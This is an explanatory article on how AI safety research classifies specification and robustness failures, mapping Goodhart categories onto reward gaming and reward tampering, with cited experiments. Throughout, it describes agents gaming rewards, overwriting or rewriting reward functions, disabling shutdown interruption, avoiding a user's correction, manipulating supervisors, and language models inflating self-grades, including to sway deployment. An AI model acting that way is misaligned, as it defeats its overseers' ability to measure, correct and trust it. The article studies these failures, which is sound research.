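By this test, the reward in a robustness problem matches the true objective, so the Goodhart categories don't apply. All Goodhart failures of the reward fall under specification. The bucket is an example of causal Goodhart, because it changes what the agent sees without watering anything. Even the board with an enemy on it isn't adversarial Goodhart. The enemy hides the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open, but the designers want the agent to find the reward, so the enemy has no faulty proxy to exploit.

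A proxy inside the agent can still fail. On another robustness board, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points and a gold coin is worth 50, but an agent that drinks the whisky then moves at random most of the time. Rainbow normally estimates how well it would do if it could follow its best policy, which it can't do after drinking, so it drank the whisky and scored lower. A version that learned from the actions it actually took avoided the flask. The test therefore only rules out a Goodhart failure between the true objective and the reward, and doesn't cover the agent's own estimates of that reward.

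Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve higher priority than robustness problems, because an agent has a reason to overcome robustness problems itself. For example, it earns more reward by finding a better way across the lava, but it has no reason to correct a faulty reward function.

Researchers sometimes disagree about how to classify a problem. In the off-switch gridworld, one square stops the agent half the time, and the agent can press a button to disable this interruption. Leike and colleagues treat this as a specification problem because the reward favors pressing the button and the hidden performance function doesn't. ICLR lists interruptibility under assurance. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the gridworlds, later put interference with a shutdown button in the same group as tampering.

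### The four gaps

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, tried to match DeepMind's classification with Garrabrant's categories. Design problems, such as side effects, are gaps between the ideal and design specifications. Emergent problems, such as tampering, are gaps between the design specification and the revealed specification, which is the objective you would infer from the agent's behavior. Krakovna and Kumar proposed that design problems are regressional or extremal and that emergent problems are causal.

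Krakovna and Kumar added a model specification between the ideal and design specifications to separate regressional from extremal Goodhart. The model specification is the best proxy that the chosen formalism allows. In reinforcement learning, this is the reward function that best captures the designer's preferences using only the states in the agent's model of the world. They also added an implementation specification between the design and revealed specifications. The design specification is a high-level description of what the system should execute, and the implementation specification is what a computer can run, including the code for the agent and its environment.

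With five levels there are four gaps, which the mug robot can illustrate:

| Gap | Example | Goodhart category |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The robot has no sensor for how full a mug is | Regressional |
| Model to design | The reward leaves out a vase that the robot can see | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The robot moves the marker that tells its camera where the table is | Causal |
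| Implementation to revealed | The robot trained in daylight and drops the mug in the dark | None (robustness) |

Without a sensor for fullness, even the best possible reward overrates some trips and underrates others. Choosing the trips with the highest rewards then also favors the overrated ones, which is regressional Goodhart. The marker example is causal Goodhart because the true objective (U*) normally affects the reward (U), as when a mug on the table gives a high score, but the robot changes the marker (W), which also affects the reward. The diagram is U* → U ← W. In other cases, W could be the reward function's parameters, which an agent might edit so that the function rewards rocks instead of diamonds, or the human feedback from which the reward is learned.

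### Local and global maxima

Krakovna and Kumar's argument for the two kinds of design problem is about where the true objective and the proxy peak. The true objective peaks at the best behavior, M*. A designer usually tries to choose a proxy that also peaks at M*, and she can fail in different ways.

In specification gaming, M* is only a local maximum of the proxy. It scores higher than anything similar, but something very different scores higher still. Suppose the mug robot can move at speeds from 1 to 10. It earns 2 points per unit of speed and loses 1 point for each tenth of the coffee it spills. It spills nothing up to speed 3, half the coffee at speed 4, and all of it from speed 5 upwards. The designer agrees with this scoring, except that an empty mug is worth nothing to her at any speed.

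| Speed | Coffee spilled | Reward (U) | True value (U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | None | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Half | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | All | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | All | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | All | 10 | 0 |

A robot that starts slowly and adjusts its speed in small steps settles at 3, which is what the designer wants. A robot that tries every speed ends up crossing the room at 10, because once the mug is empty there's nothing left to spill. The reward equals the true value at every speed up to 5 but is only weakly related to it at higher speeds. This is why Krakovna and Kumar classify gaming as a change of regime, one of the two forms of extremal Goodhart. They describe the boat race the same way.

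Krakovna and Kumar say that in a side effect, M* is still a global maximum of the proxy, but not the only one. If the reward ignores the vase, a careful trip and a trip that smashes the vase can both earn 6 points. Far more behaviors therefore maximize the proxy than maximize the true objective, and most of them are bad. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as model insufficiency, the other form of extremal Goodhart, because the proxy left out something that made no difference as long as nobody was breaking vases.

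This description doesn't quite fit the side-effects board in the gridworlds. There, the agent should take a longer route to avoid pushing a box somewhere it can't be moved back from. But the agent loses a point for every step, so the careful route earns less than the careless one and doesn't maximize the reward. Side effects probably take this form most often, since care usually takes time. The failure is still extremal, but it doesn't require a tie between good and bad behavior.

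Each gap has its own remedies, which was part of the purpose of the mapping. For design problems, Krakovna and Kumar recommend taking the proxy less literally:

- A quantilizer chooses at random from the better options in some ordinary range, instead of taking the single best one. If people carry mugs at speeds 1 to 3, it won't try 10.
- Inverse reward design treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, so the robot is cautious in situations she didn't consider.
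- An impact measure penalizes changes to the surroundings, which can protect a vase that nobody mentioned.

For tampering, they recommend changing the causal structure so that the agent gains nothing by interfering.

### When the reward is right and the agent still fails

Krakovna and Kumar have no separate Goodhart category for the gap between implementation and revealed behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues studied failures of this kind, in which an agent gets correct feedback in training but still learns the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from sphere to sphere and was repeatedly penalized.

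"Robustness failure" describes this case better than extremal Goodhart does. Although "follow the bot" could be called a proxy for "visit the spheres in the right order", the relation between them broke because the researchers swapped the bot, not because of optimization.

Another of their experiments comes closer to Goodhart. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. The agent's success at chopping pushed it out of the range where chopping faster increased its reward, which is extremal Goodhart even though the reward was correct throughout.

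In an update to their post, Krakovna and Kumar accounted for such cases by considering mesa-optimizers, which are learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. They placed the problem in the gap between implementation and revealed behavior. But if you treat the main agent as the designer and the mesa-optimizer as the system it designed, any of the four Goodhart categories can appear. For example, a mesa-optimizer whose goal is approximately right is a regressional case, and one that only pretends to share the goal is an adversarial case.

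### Where the mapping breaks down

Krakovna and Kumar weren't sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal failures, because a poor choice of model can be wrong in systematic ways. For example, suppose the mug robot's software accepts only rewards proportional to speed. A reward of 2 points per unit of speed matches the true value exactly at speeds 1 to 3, where people carry mugs, but it makes the robot move at speed 10. Fitting the reward to all ten speeds by least squares doesn't help, because the best fit is still positive, at about 0.1 points per unit, so speed 10 still earns the most reward.

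This failure lies in the gap between ideal and model because the formalism is at fault, but it is an extremal Goodhart failure. Manheim and Garrabrant would agree, because they name a preference for simpler measures as one cause of model insufficiency.

The gap between model and design also contains causal failures. The cleaning robot that earned a point per cup of bleach poured the bleach down the drain. Its designer chose a bad proxy when she could have rewarded it for clean floors. The robot didn't tamper with anything, and the code did what she intended, but the failure is still causal. Krakovna and Kumar look for causal Goodhart in the implementation, while Garrabrant's category also covers a robot that manipulates whatever a badly designed reward counts.

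Flaws in the implementation also don't always lead to tampering. The first cleaning robot had a good design but a bad implementation, because its designer accidentally swapped the values for the kitchen and the attic in the code. The robot only cleaned, without tampering, and the failure is extremal because the reward and the true objective diverged only once the hour was fully used. In a June 2020 comment, Krakovna herself placed mistaken assumptions about the environment at the implementation level, alongside tampering.

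These cases show that the gaps and the Goodhart categories only partly overlap. The speeding robot is both a design problem and extremal. The wasted bleach is a design problem but not extremal, and the reward that had to be proportional to speed is extremal but not a design problem in this sense. The implementation gap and causal Goodhart also overlap only partly. Of these two categories, the moved marker belongs to both, the swapped numbers only to the implementation gap, and the wasted bleach only to causal Goodhart.

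Krakovna and Kumar concluded that adversarial Goodhart can occur anywhere between the ideal and implementation specifications, rather than in one particular gap, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U* and U. Krakovna had at first considered it an emergent problem. Someone who wants the vase broken could place it on the robot's shortest route, which exploits the design, or put a false table marker behind it, which exploits the camera.

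In a later review of the post, Krakovna wrote that she thought she still endorsed the mapping. She had hoped that other people would propose different ways to match the two schemes, but few did. She took this as a sign that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought. Low interest from other researchers is hardly any evidence about whether the mapping is correct. It works well as a first guess about where to look for a fault, but reading it as a set of definitions leads to mistakes.

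### When the reward is a learned model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents reward models as a way to avoid specification problems, on the assumption that a system can learn accurately enough what users want. Leike and colleagues had similarly argued about the gridworlds that the specification problem would disappear if a reward predictor learned the hidden performance function, but that an agent could still game a predictor that was slightly wrong where feedback was scarce.

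Suppose a reward model trained only on ratings of ordinary answers gives a very high score to a bizarre answer that any rater would reject. For the language model being trained, this is a specification problem, because its reward differs from what the designers want. For the reward model, it's a robustness problem, because predicting ratings was the right task but the model failed at it on an unfamiliar input. The Goodhart category is extremal in both descriptions.

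Recent papers describe reward hacking as a problem of both specification and robustness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, where the learned reward r̂ stands in for the true utility u. It adds that robustness methods are valuable because training shifts the language model towards answers that were rare or absent in the ratings. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests a reward model's robustness by checking whether ordinary training finds and exploits its weaknesses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to do well under an adversarially chosen reward, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods.

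Suppose the raters like flattery. A reward model that gives flattering answers high scores has predicted the ratings correctly, so it is robust, but the specification is wrong for both systems. Collecting ratings of more unusual answers would help with the bizarre answer but not with the flattery. This difference is a good practical reason to keep the two labels separate, even though the language model exploits both errors in the same way.

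Some definitions make it difficult to separate specification from robustness. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm as parts of the specification. If the choice of ratings counts too, then training a reward model on too few ratings is also a misspecification by the designer, and few failures are left to classify as robustness problems.

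A learned reward also weakens the argument that robustness problems correct themselves. Training gives an agent an incentive to get better at crossing lava, but it gives a language model no incentive to make its reward model more robust, because the language model gets more reward when the reward model is easy to fool. The reward model's robustness problem therefore persists, as a specification problem does.

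### The division in 2025 and 2026

Official documents still use these terms, but often arrange them differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, follows the stages of safety engineering, in which developers specify what they want, validate that it's desirable, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. Reward hacking comes under specification and validation, as it would have in 2018. Robustness testing is part of verification, and assurance is the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as expected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had the same structure.

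Validation and verification correspond closely to the two gaps Krakovna and Kumar started from. Validation compares the design with what people want, and verification compares the system's behavior with the design. A robot that smashes a vase its reward didn't cover could pass verification but should fail validation.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a "classical" framing with four kinds of accident: specification, robustness, scalable oversight and safe exploration. Scalable oversight concerns how people can judge behavior that is too long or complicated for them to evaluate reliably. Safe exploration, which was one of the robustness problems in the gridworlds, is a separate category here. Google DeepMind, where the division began, organized its defenses against misaligned AI differently in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One line of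 defense is the model itself, and the other is a set of measures around it, such as monitoring and access control, which can limit the harm if the model is misaligned.

*The Missing Layer* (2026) puts specification and robustness on separate axes of a grid rather than treating them as alternatives. Specification is one layer of oversight, and robustness is one of six concerns that run through every layer. For example, a rule about the conditions in which a system may safely operate belongs to both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows for mixed causes, and recommends tracing an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction between them before blaming the objective.

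## Reward tampering described with causal influence diagrams

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar drew tampering as U* → U ← W, where an agent changes some variable W that affects the reward U but not the true objective U*. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They use larger diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper and how to design agents without that incentive.

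### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes represent the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes represent whatever the agent maximizes (here, the reward at each step), and circular chance nodes represent everything else, such as the state of a room. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. Dotted arrows lead only into squares and show what the agent knows when it decides.

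If a cleaning robot's actions affect how much dirt is on the floor, and the dirt affects its reward, the diagram contains the path action → dirt → reward. This path is directed because all its arrows point the same way. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, contrast this with A ← B → C, a path that is not directed. In that diagram, changing A has no effect on C.

An instrumental goal is something an agent brings about as a means to reward, so the agent must be able to cause it and it must lead to more reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Wet weather may bring mud into the house and lower the robot's reward, but no path runs from the robot's actions to the weather, so the robot has no incentive to change it. The robot could warm the room, but if no path leads from temperature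 to reward, it has no incentive to do that either.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to rule out instrumental goals but not to prove that an agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram has a path through the reward function.

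A second rule is that if every directed path from X to the reward runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to learn more from it. A cleaning robot might switch on a lamp for this reason, since light helps clean the floor only by letting the robot see where to go.

### Gaming and tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* divides reward hacking into gaming and tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to some behavior. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. That process includes the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model receives, the model's code and the memory location that holds the reward. The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate reward model prevents gaming, but it doesn't help if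 the agent can overwrite the model's output. To prevent tampering, designers may have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, made a longer list. They went through the reward process node by node and asked whether each part might be wrong or misleading to begin with, and whether the agent could modify it. Apart from the boat race, these examples of theirs are hypothetical:

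| Part | Wrong or misleading to begin with | Modified by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Boat race rewards hitting the same targets repeatedly | Agent writes its own software update, which always gives the maximum |
| Observation | Vacuum cleaner points its sensors at a clean part of the room | Surveillance agent blacks out its cameras, so it sees no crime |
| Training data | Robot asks a suggestive question and gets the predictable answer | AI that runs a city submits approval of its own actions |
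| Human | Owner gives high reward because the robot threatens to break his records | Agent gives its supervisor a drug that makes him approve of anything |

The middle column is roughly gaming and the right-hand column roughly tampering. This split doesn't match the Goodhart categories, because causal failures appear in both columns. The boat race is extremal, but the vacuum cleaner that looks away from the dirt and the surveillance agent that blacks out its cameras are both causal.

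The 2021 paper, which replaced this list, concentrates on tampering and sorts it into two types. One type, reward function tampering, changes the rule that turns information into reward. It includes wireheading, where the agent changes the rule's code or output directly, and feedback tampering, where the agent influences how people train or update the rule. Everitt and Hutter illustrate wireheading with a program that manages a computer system. The program finds a variable in memory that is perfectly correlated with its reward, raises it far beyond the normal range, and encrypts the system so nobody can lower it.

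Input tampering corrupts the information that the rule receives without changing the rule itself. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both types with a gridworld in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. In the version for reward function tampering, the board has one diamond and two rocks. The user wants diamonds and doesn't want rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent observes this reward instead:

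observed reward = d × (diamonds in goal area) + r × (rocks in goal area)

The parameters d and r are each either +1 or −1, and each has its own square on the board. If the agent steps on one of these squares, that parameter changes sign. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, d = +1 and r = −1. Both start with the opposite values, so at first the agent gains points for rocks and loses points for diamonds.

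| Delivered | Intended reward (d = +1, r = −1) | Initial reward (d = −1, r = +1) | Reward after tampering (d = +1, r = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamond and both rocks | −1 | 1 | 3 |

A standard agent gets the most observed reward by flipping d to +1, avoiding the user and delivering everything. It observes a reward of 3, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. In the diagram, two directed paths run from the agent's action to the reward, one through the objects and one through the parameters. The designer wants the agent to use only the path through the objects.

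In one remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, the agent scores its plans with its current reward function. Under the initial function, flipping d and delivering everything scores 1, while delivering the two rocks scores 2, so the agent no longer has a reason to flip anything.

Whether this is enough depends on how the agent plans. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behavior, it has an incentive to avoid the user. It then delivers both rocks for an intended reward of −2, which is worse than what the user gets from the agent that flips d. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the parameters and the agent delivers the diamond. The first kind of planning is useful when the reward function is already good, because the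 agent then protects it from accidents and hackers.

Another design has no reward function for the agent to modify. The agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants, and goes to the user as soon as possible. Under certain assumptions, every path from the feedback to the reward runs through the agent's decisions, so its only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. This incentive can still be harmful, since the agent might forcibly interrogate the user.

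In the input-tampering version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

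Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because that function also gives fake diamonds a high score. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamond is, and has reason to, since the pictures may come off later. But this works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could earn undeserved reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

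### Matching tampering with causal Goodhart

Input tampering, like the fever drug, is an intervention on an intermediary. Diamonds normally affect the image, and the image affects the reward, but the agent changes the image. Kaddour and colleagues explain such interventions with a lawn sprinkler that normally runs according to the season. Once you switch it on by hand, the season no longer determines whether it runs, so you delete the arrow from season to sprinkler. Four fake diamonds likewise cut the link between the real diamonds and the image. One fake diamond only weakens that link, because the other three squares still show what is there.

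Wireheading is metric manipulation when the agent overwrites the stored reward or replaces the code with a program that always returns the maximum. If the agent only flips the parameter d, a diamond still adds 1 to its reward, as the user wants, but so does a rock. Krakovna and Kumar's diagram describes this case better than metric manipulation does, because the reward still depends on the true objective but also on something the agent controls.

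Feedback tampering fits the Goodhart categories least well because Manheim and Garrabrant's causal diagrams don't show how the metric came to be. Their nodes are the goal, the metric and sometimes a third variable X. Feedback tampering interferes with the chain from what the user wants, through the feedback, to the reward function. It is more like persuading a manufacturer to print a different scale on every new thermometer than like taking a fever drug, which changes what one thermometer reads.

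This doesn't require a fifth Goodhart category. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart broadly enough to include any action by the regulator that makes the relationship collapse, and Krakovna and Kumar list human feedback among the variables that W could stand for. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses a different scheme, which sorts the causes of Goodhart problems by structure, function and randomness. A change in how the reward function works would probably be easier to place in that scheme.

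The agent that avoids the user is harder to classify. It preserves an error in the initial reward function without modifying anything, and that function never tracked the true objective, so no relationship between the two collapsed. The case is a causal failure only if the user's correction counts as part of the proxy, which is reasonable here because the designer relied on the correction to make the reward match what the user wanted.

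The tampering types divide one part of causal Goodhart into separate failures. This is useful because a remedy for wireheading may do nothing to prevent fake diamonds. The types don't cover causal failures that involve no tampering, such as building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

This limited refinement holds for agents that plan or learn actions to raise their reward, but not for every way of finding a high score. Suppose a designer records a thousand runs of an agent that moves at random, and keeps the run with the highest final reward. If the agent visits the user and never touches the parameters, its final reward equals the intended reward and can't exceed 1. In a run that ends with a reward of 3, the agent must have happened to step on a parameter square. The agent has tampered, but the designer has only selected among finished runs, so the failure is extremal by Manheim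 and Garrabrant's definitions.

### Why tampering depends on the designer's assumptions

A plain decision process lists the states, the actions, how each action changes the state, and the reward in each state. In such a list, stepping on the square for d is just a move that makes later rewards larger, like picking up a key that opens a treasure room in a video game. To call stepping on the square tampering, you need to know that the square represents part of the reward function, and under what conditions the designer expected the reward function to match what she wanted. In the gridworld, these conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

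Classifying a case as causal Goodhart requires less information, because you don't have to know which parts of the world belong to the reward process. You do have to know the true objective, which the list also leaves out, and how the agent's action affects both the objective and the reward.

The robot that pours bleach down the drain is gaming a bad reward function if its designer chose to reward bleach use. If she chose to reward cleaning and installed a bleach meter to measure it, the robot is tampering with the input. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, and both are examples of causal Goodhart.

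Researchers distinguish tampering from gaming in different ways. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* counts interference with observations as tampering rather than gaming, while Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a type of gaming. Everitt and Hutter listed the GPS bug in 2018 as an error in the design of the observation function, but the 2021 paper lists it as input tampering.

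Identifying input tampering also requires a judgment about what counts as normal variation. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and most designers would allow that. Whether it may close its eyes depends on what the designer had in mind. The definition must also refer to the features that matter for the task. If a robot holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on how dirty the actual floor is.

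### Who counts as the optimizer

Krakovna and Kumar classify tampering as causal Goodhart, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. It treats the models in its own experiments as too weak to do this. An agent that rewrites its reward function seems to fit both descriptions.

As with the cleaning robot, the right label depends on whether the trained agent is the designer's instrument or a second party. If it is an instrument, flipping d is causal Goodhart, like a teacher changing the grades in her own book. If it is a second party, flipping d is adversarial Goodhart, like breeding cobras for the bounty. "Causal" is the better label in the rocks and diamonds gridworld because the agent there has no goal apart from its reward.

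Language models are harder to classify because they learn from huge amounts of text first, and may have acquired other aims before anyone trains them on a reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, warn that a model with enough awareness of its situation might inflate its own grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward. The model would be exploiting the measure for its own purpose, which is adversarial Goodhart.

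Treating the agent as a second party would add the adversarial label but keep the causal one. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a cobra effect can work through any of their causal forms, and they describe the normal version as metric manipulation by a second party. The second party finds a cause of the metric that the regulator hadn't observed, or that had always been constant, and changes it. The parameter squares are a cause of this kind, since nobody steps on them in a run that goes as planned.

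### Tampering experiments on language models

Coding agents sometimes alter the tests that check their work, but most deliberate experiments on tampering use artificial setups. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments they could game. Some models then tampered directly with their own reward. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but retraining did not eliminate it.

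*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers that experiment in a review of 19 studies. The reviewers rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Two studies provided evidence of reward hacking, but neither showed that it arises under natural conditions. None of the 19 studies got a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favors striking positive results.

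#### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested a simpler form of tampering, in which a model grades its own work. They first proved that inflating the grade is the best strategy under certain conditions. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, an honest step earns at most r < 1 on average, and the agent can always get 1 by tampering. Tampering at every step is then optimal because it always earns the maximum. An agent that works honestly for one step loses at least 1 − r on average and can't recover it later. If honest summaries earn at most 0.2, for instance, each one lowers the agent's reward by at least 0.8.

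They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, on classifying film reviews and on summarizing news articles. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In the second condition, "Selfgrade", the model graded its own answer, and this grade was the reward. In the third, "Honest", the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. Comparing the last two shows how much of the inflation comes from the grade's effect on the reward.

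On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy, measured by comparing its summaries with reference ones, was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but was still right about 75% of the time, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

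In the Honest condition, where grading had no effect on the reward, the models still graded their summaries about 0.55 too high. By subtraction, letting the grade control the reward added about 0.37, less than half of the total inflation. For arithmetic and film reviews, the Honest condition showed almost no inflation or even deflation. Africa and Ting attribute the summary inflation in the Honest condition to ordinary overconfidence, so it isn't evidence that the models had some other goal.

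In this experiment too, inflated grades count as tampering only because the designer assumed the grading would be honest. The training program used the grade as the reward, exactly as written, and the models never touched any code. Africa and Ting call the behavior wireheading, meaning tampering with the observation channel, whereas Everitt and colleagues use that word for changing the reward function's code or output. In Goodhart terms, inflating the grades is metric manipulation, because the model sets the measure directly.

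#### Language models in the gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them. One board was the tomato garden, where a bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato look watered. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These are the average scores on that board:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
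|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps for the first three models are what you would expect if they used the bucket. But the highest possible observed reward is roughly 55, so none of them came close to exploiting the bucket fully. The prompts also didn't describe the task or the reward, so a model could have moved under the bucket by accident. On the off-switch board, Qwen3-235B-Thinking similarly got a high safety score by accident, because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect.

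Such an accident would still be input tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because it changes the relation between the tomatoes and the reward function's input. But it wouldn't be a Goodhart failure, since Manheim and Garrabrant require optimization to cause the collapse. The two algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained on this board in 2017 are better evidence of a Goodhart failure, because they learned from the reward to use the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning, but on other boards, which had no bucket. That training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward.

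## How collections of specification gaming examples are sorted

Everitt and colleagues used diagrams of the reward process to work out what could go wrong, whereas collections of examples start with cases that researchers have seen. These cases are usually called specification gaming, meaning behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

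### The two main collections

Victoria Krakovna started a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples in April 2018, with 30 entries. Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and she checks whether it fits the definition. *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), reports around 60 entries by April 2020. A later copy, with entries up to 2023, has 69. The copy's title, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, is misleading, because goal misgeneralization happens even when the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) treats those failures separately, and there is a separate list for them.

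*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of an earlier version of the list, has columns for the title, description, video or image, authors, original source and the person who pointed out the case. The later copy adds columns for the type of AI, the intended goal and the misspecified goal. Neither has a column for the cause of the failure, so the entries are sorted only by type of AI. Of the 69 entries, 26 come from evolutionary methods, 24 from reinforcement learning, 7 from language models and the rest from smaller groups.

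The other main collection is about digital evolution, which includes genetic algorithms and usually selects designs by a score called a fitness function. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked researchers for first-hand stories, received 90 and published 32. They found that the stories fell roughly into four groups:

- *Misspecified fitness functions*, where the score differed from what the experimenter wanted.
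- *Unintended debugging*, where evolution exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware.
- *Exceeded experimenter expectations*, where evolution found a legitimate solution that nobody had foreseen.
- *Convergence with biology*, where the result resembled something in nature.

Only the first two groups are about gaming. The collection's subject is surprise, and a surprise can be welcome.

### The 2020 grouping by cause

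The DeepMind article supplies what the spreadsheet lacks. Krakovna and colleagues go through five possible causes of specification gaming:

- *Badly designed reward shaping.* Shaping means giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal, so that it learns faster.
- *A badly specified outcome.* The reward for the final result leaves out something the designer cares about.
- *Errors in a reward learned from human feedback.* Either the people giving feedback were wrong, or the reward model generalized poorly from what they told it.
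- *Mistaken assumptions about the domain.* Bugs in simulators belong here.
- *Reward tampering.* The designer assumed that the agent couldn't affect the specification itself.

At the end they reduce these causes to three challenges: capturing the human concept of the task, avoiding mistaken assumptions, and avoiding tampering. The first challenge covers the first three causes.

Shaping can go wrong even when each reward looks sensible. One entry in the list is a 1998 bicycle simulation in which the agent earned reward for getting closer to a goal but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal. Suppose each meter of approach earns 1 point. A loop from 10 meters away to 8 and back earns 2 points every time. If the agent also lost 1 point for each meter of retreat, the loop would earn nothing. This second kind of shaping is called potential-based. Every position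 has a fixed value, and the agent earns or loses the change in that value, which leaves the best policy the same as without shaping.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the boat-racing agent that went in circles. The game, CoastRunners, is a race that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing its turns to knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

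Krakovna and colleagues use the boat as their example of bad shaping. By OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's own score, not something added to help the agent learn. You could say the game's designers did the shaping, but you could equally call the case a badly specified outcome or a mistaken assumption about the game.

The boat race example also has two Goodhart labels. Krakovna and Kumar called it extremal, and the scores support that label, because the boat scored more by circling than anyone can by completing the course normally. If circling had earned less than racing, the agent would have had no reason to circle. But the failure also needed a causal mechanism, since the boat earned its points without making progress, like the robot that poured bleach down the drain.

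### The flipped Lego block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never produce a stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. In one set of rewards, reaching the brick was worth 0.125, grasping it 0.25 and stacking it 1.

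While the researchers were designing these rewards, the agent learned to flip the brick over. According to the DeepMind article, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the agent could raise by turning the brick upside down without lifting it. The researchers changed the rewards, and their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

The article presents this as a badly specified outcome. Popov and colleagues instead attribute it to the grasping reward, a shaping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. So the article's example of a bad outcome involved shaping by the researchers, but its example of bad shaping did not. The lesson about each reward still holds, but the headings are less reliable than they look.

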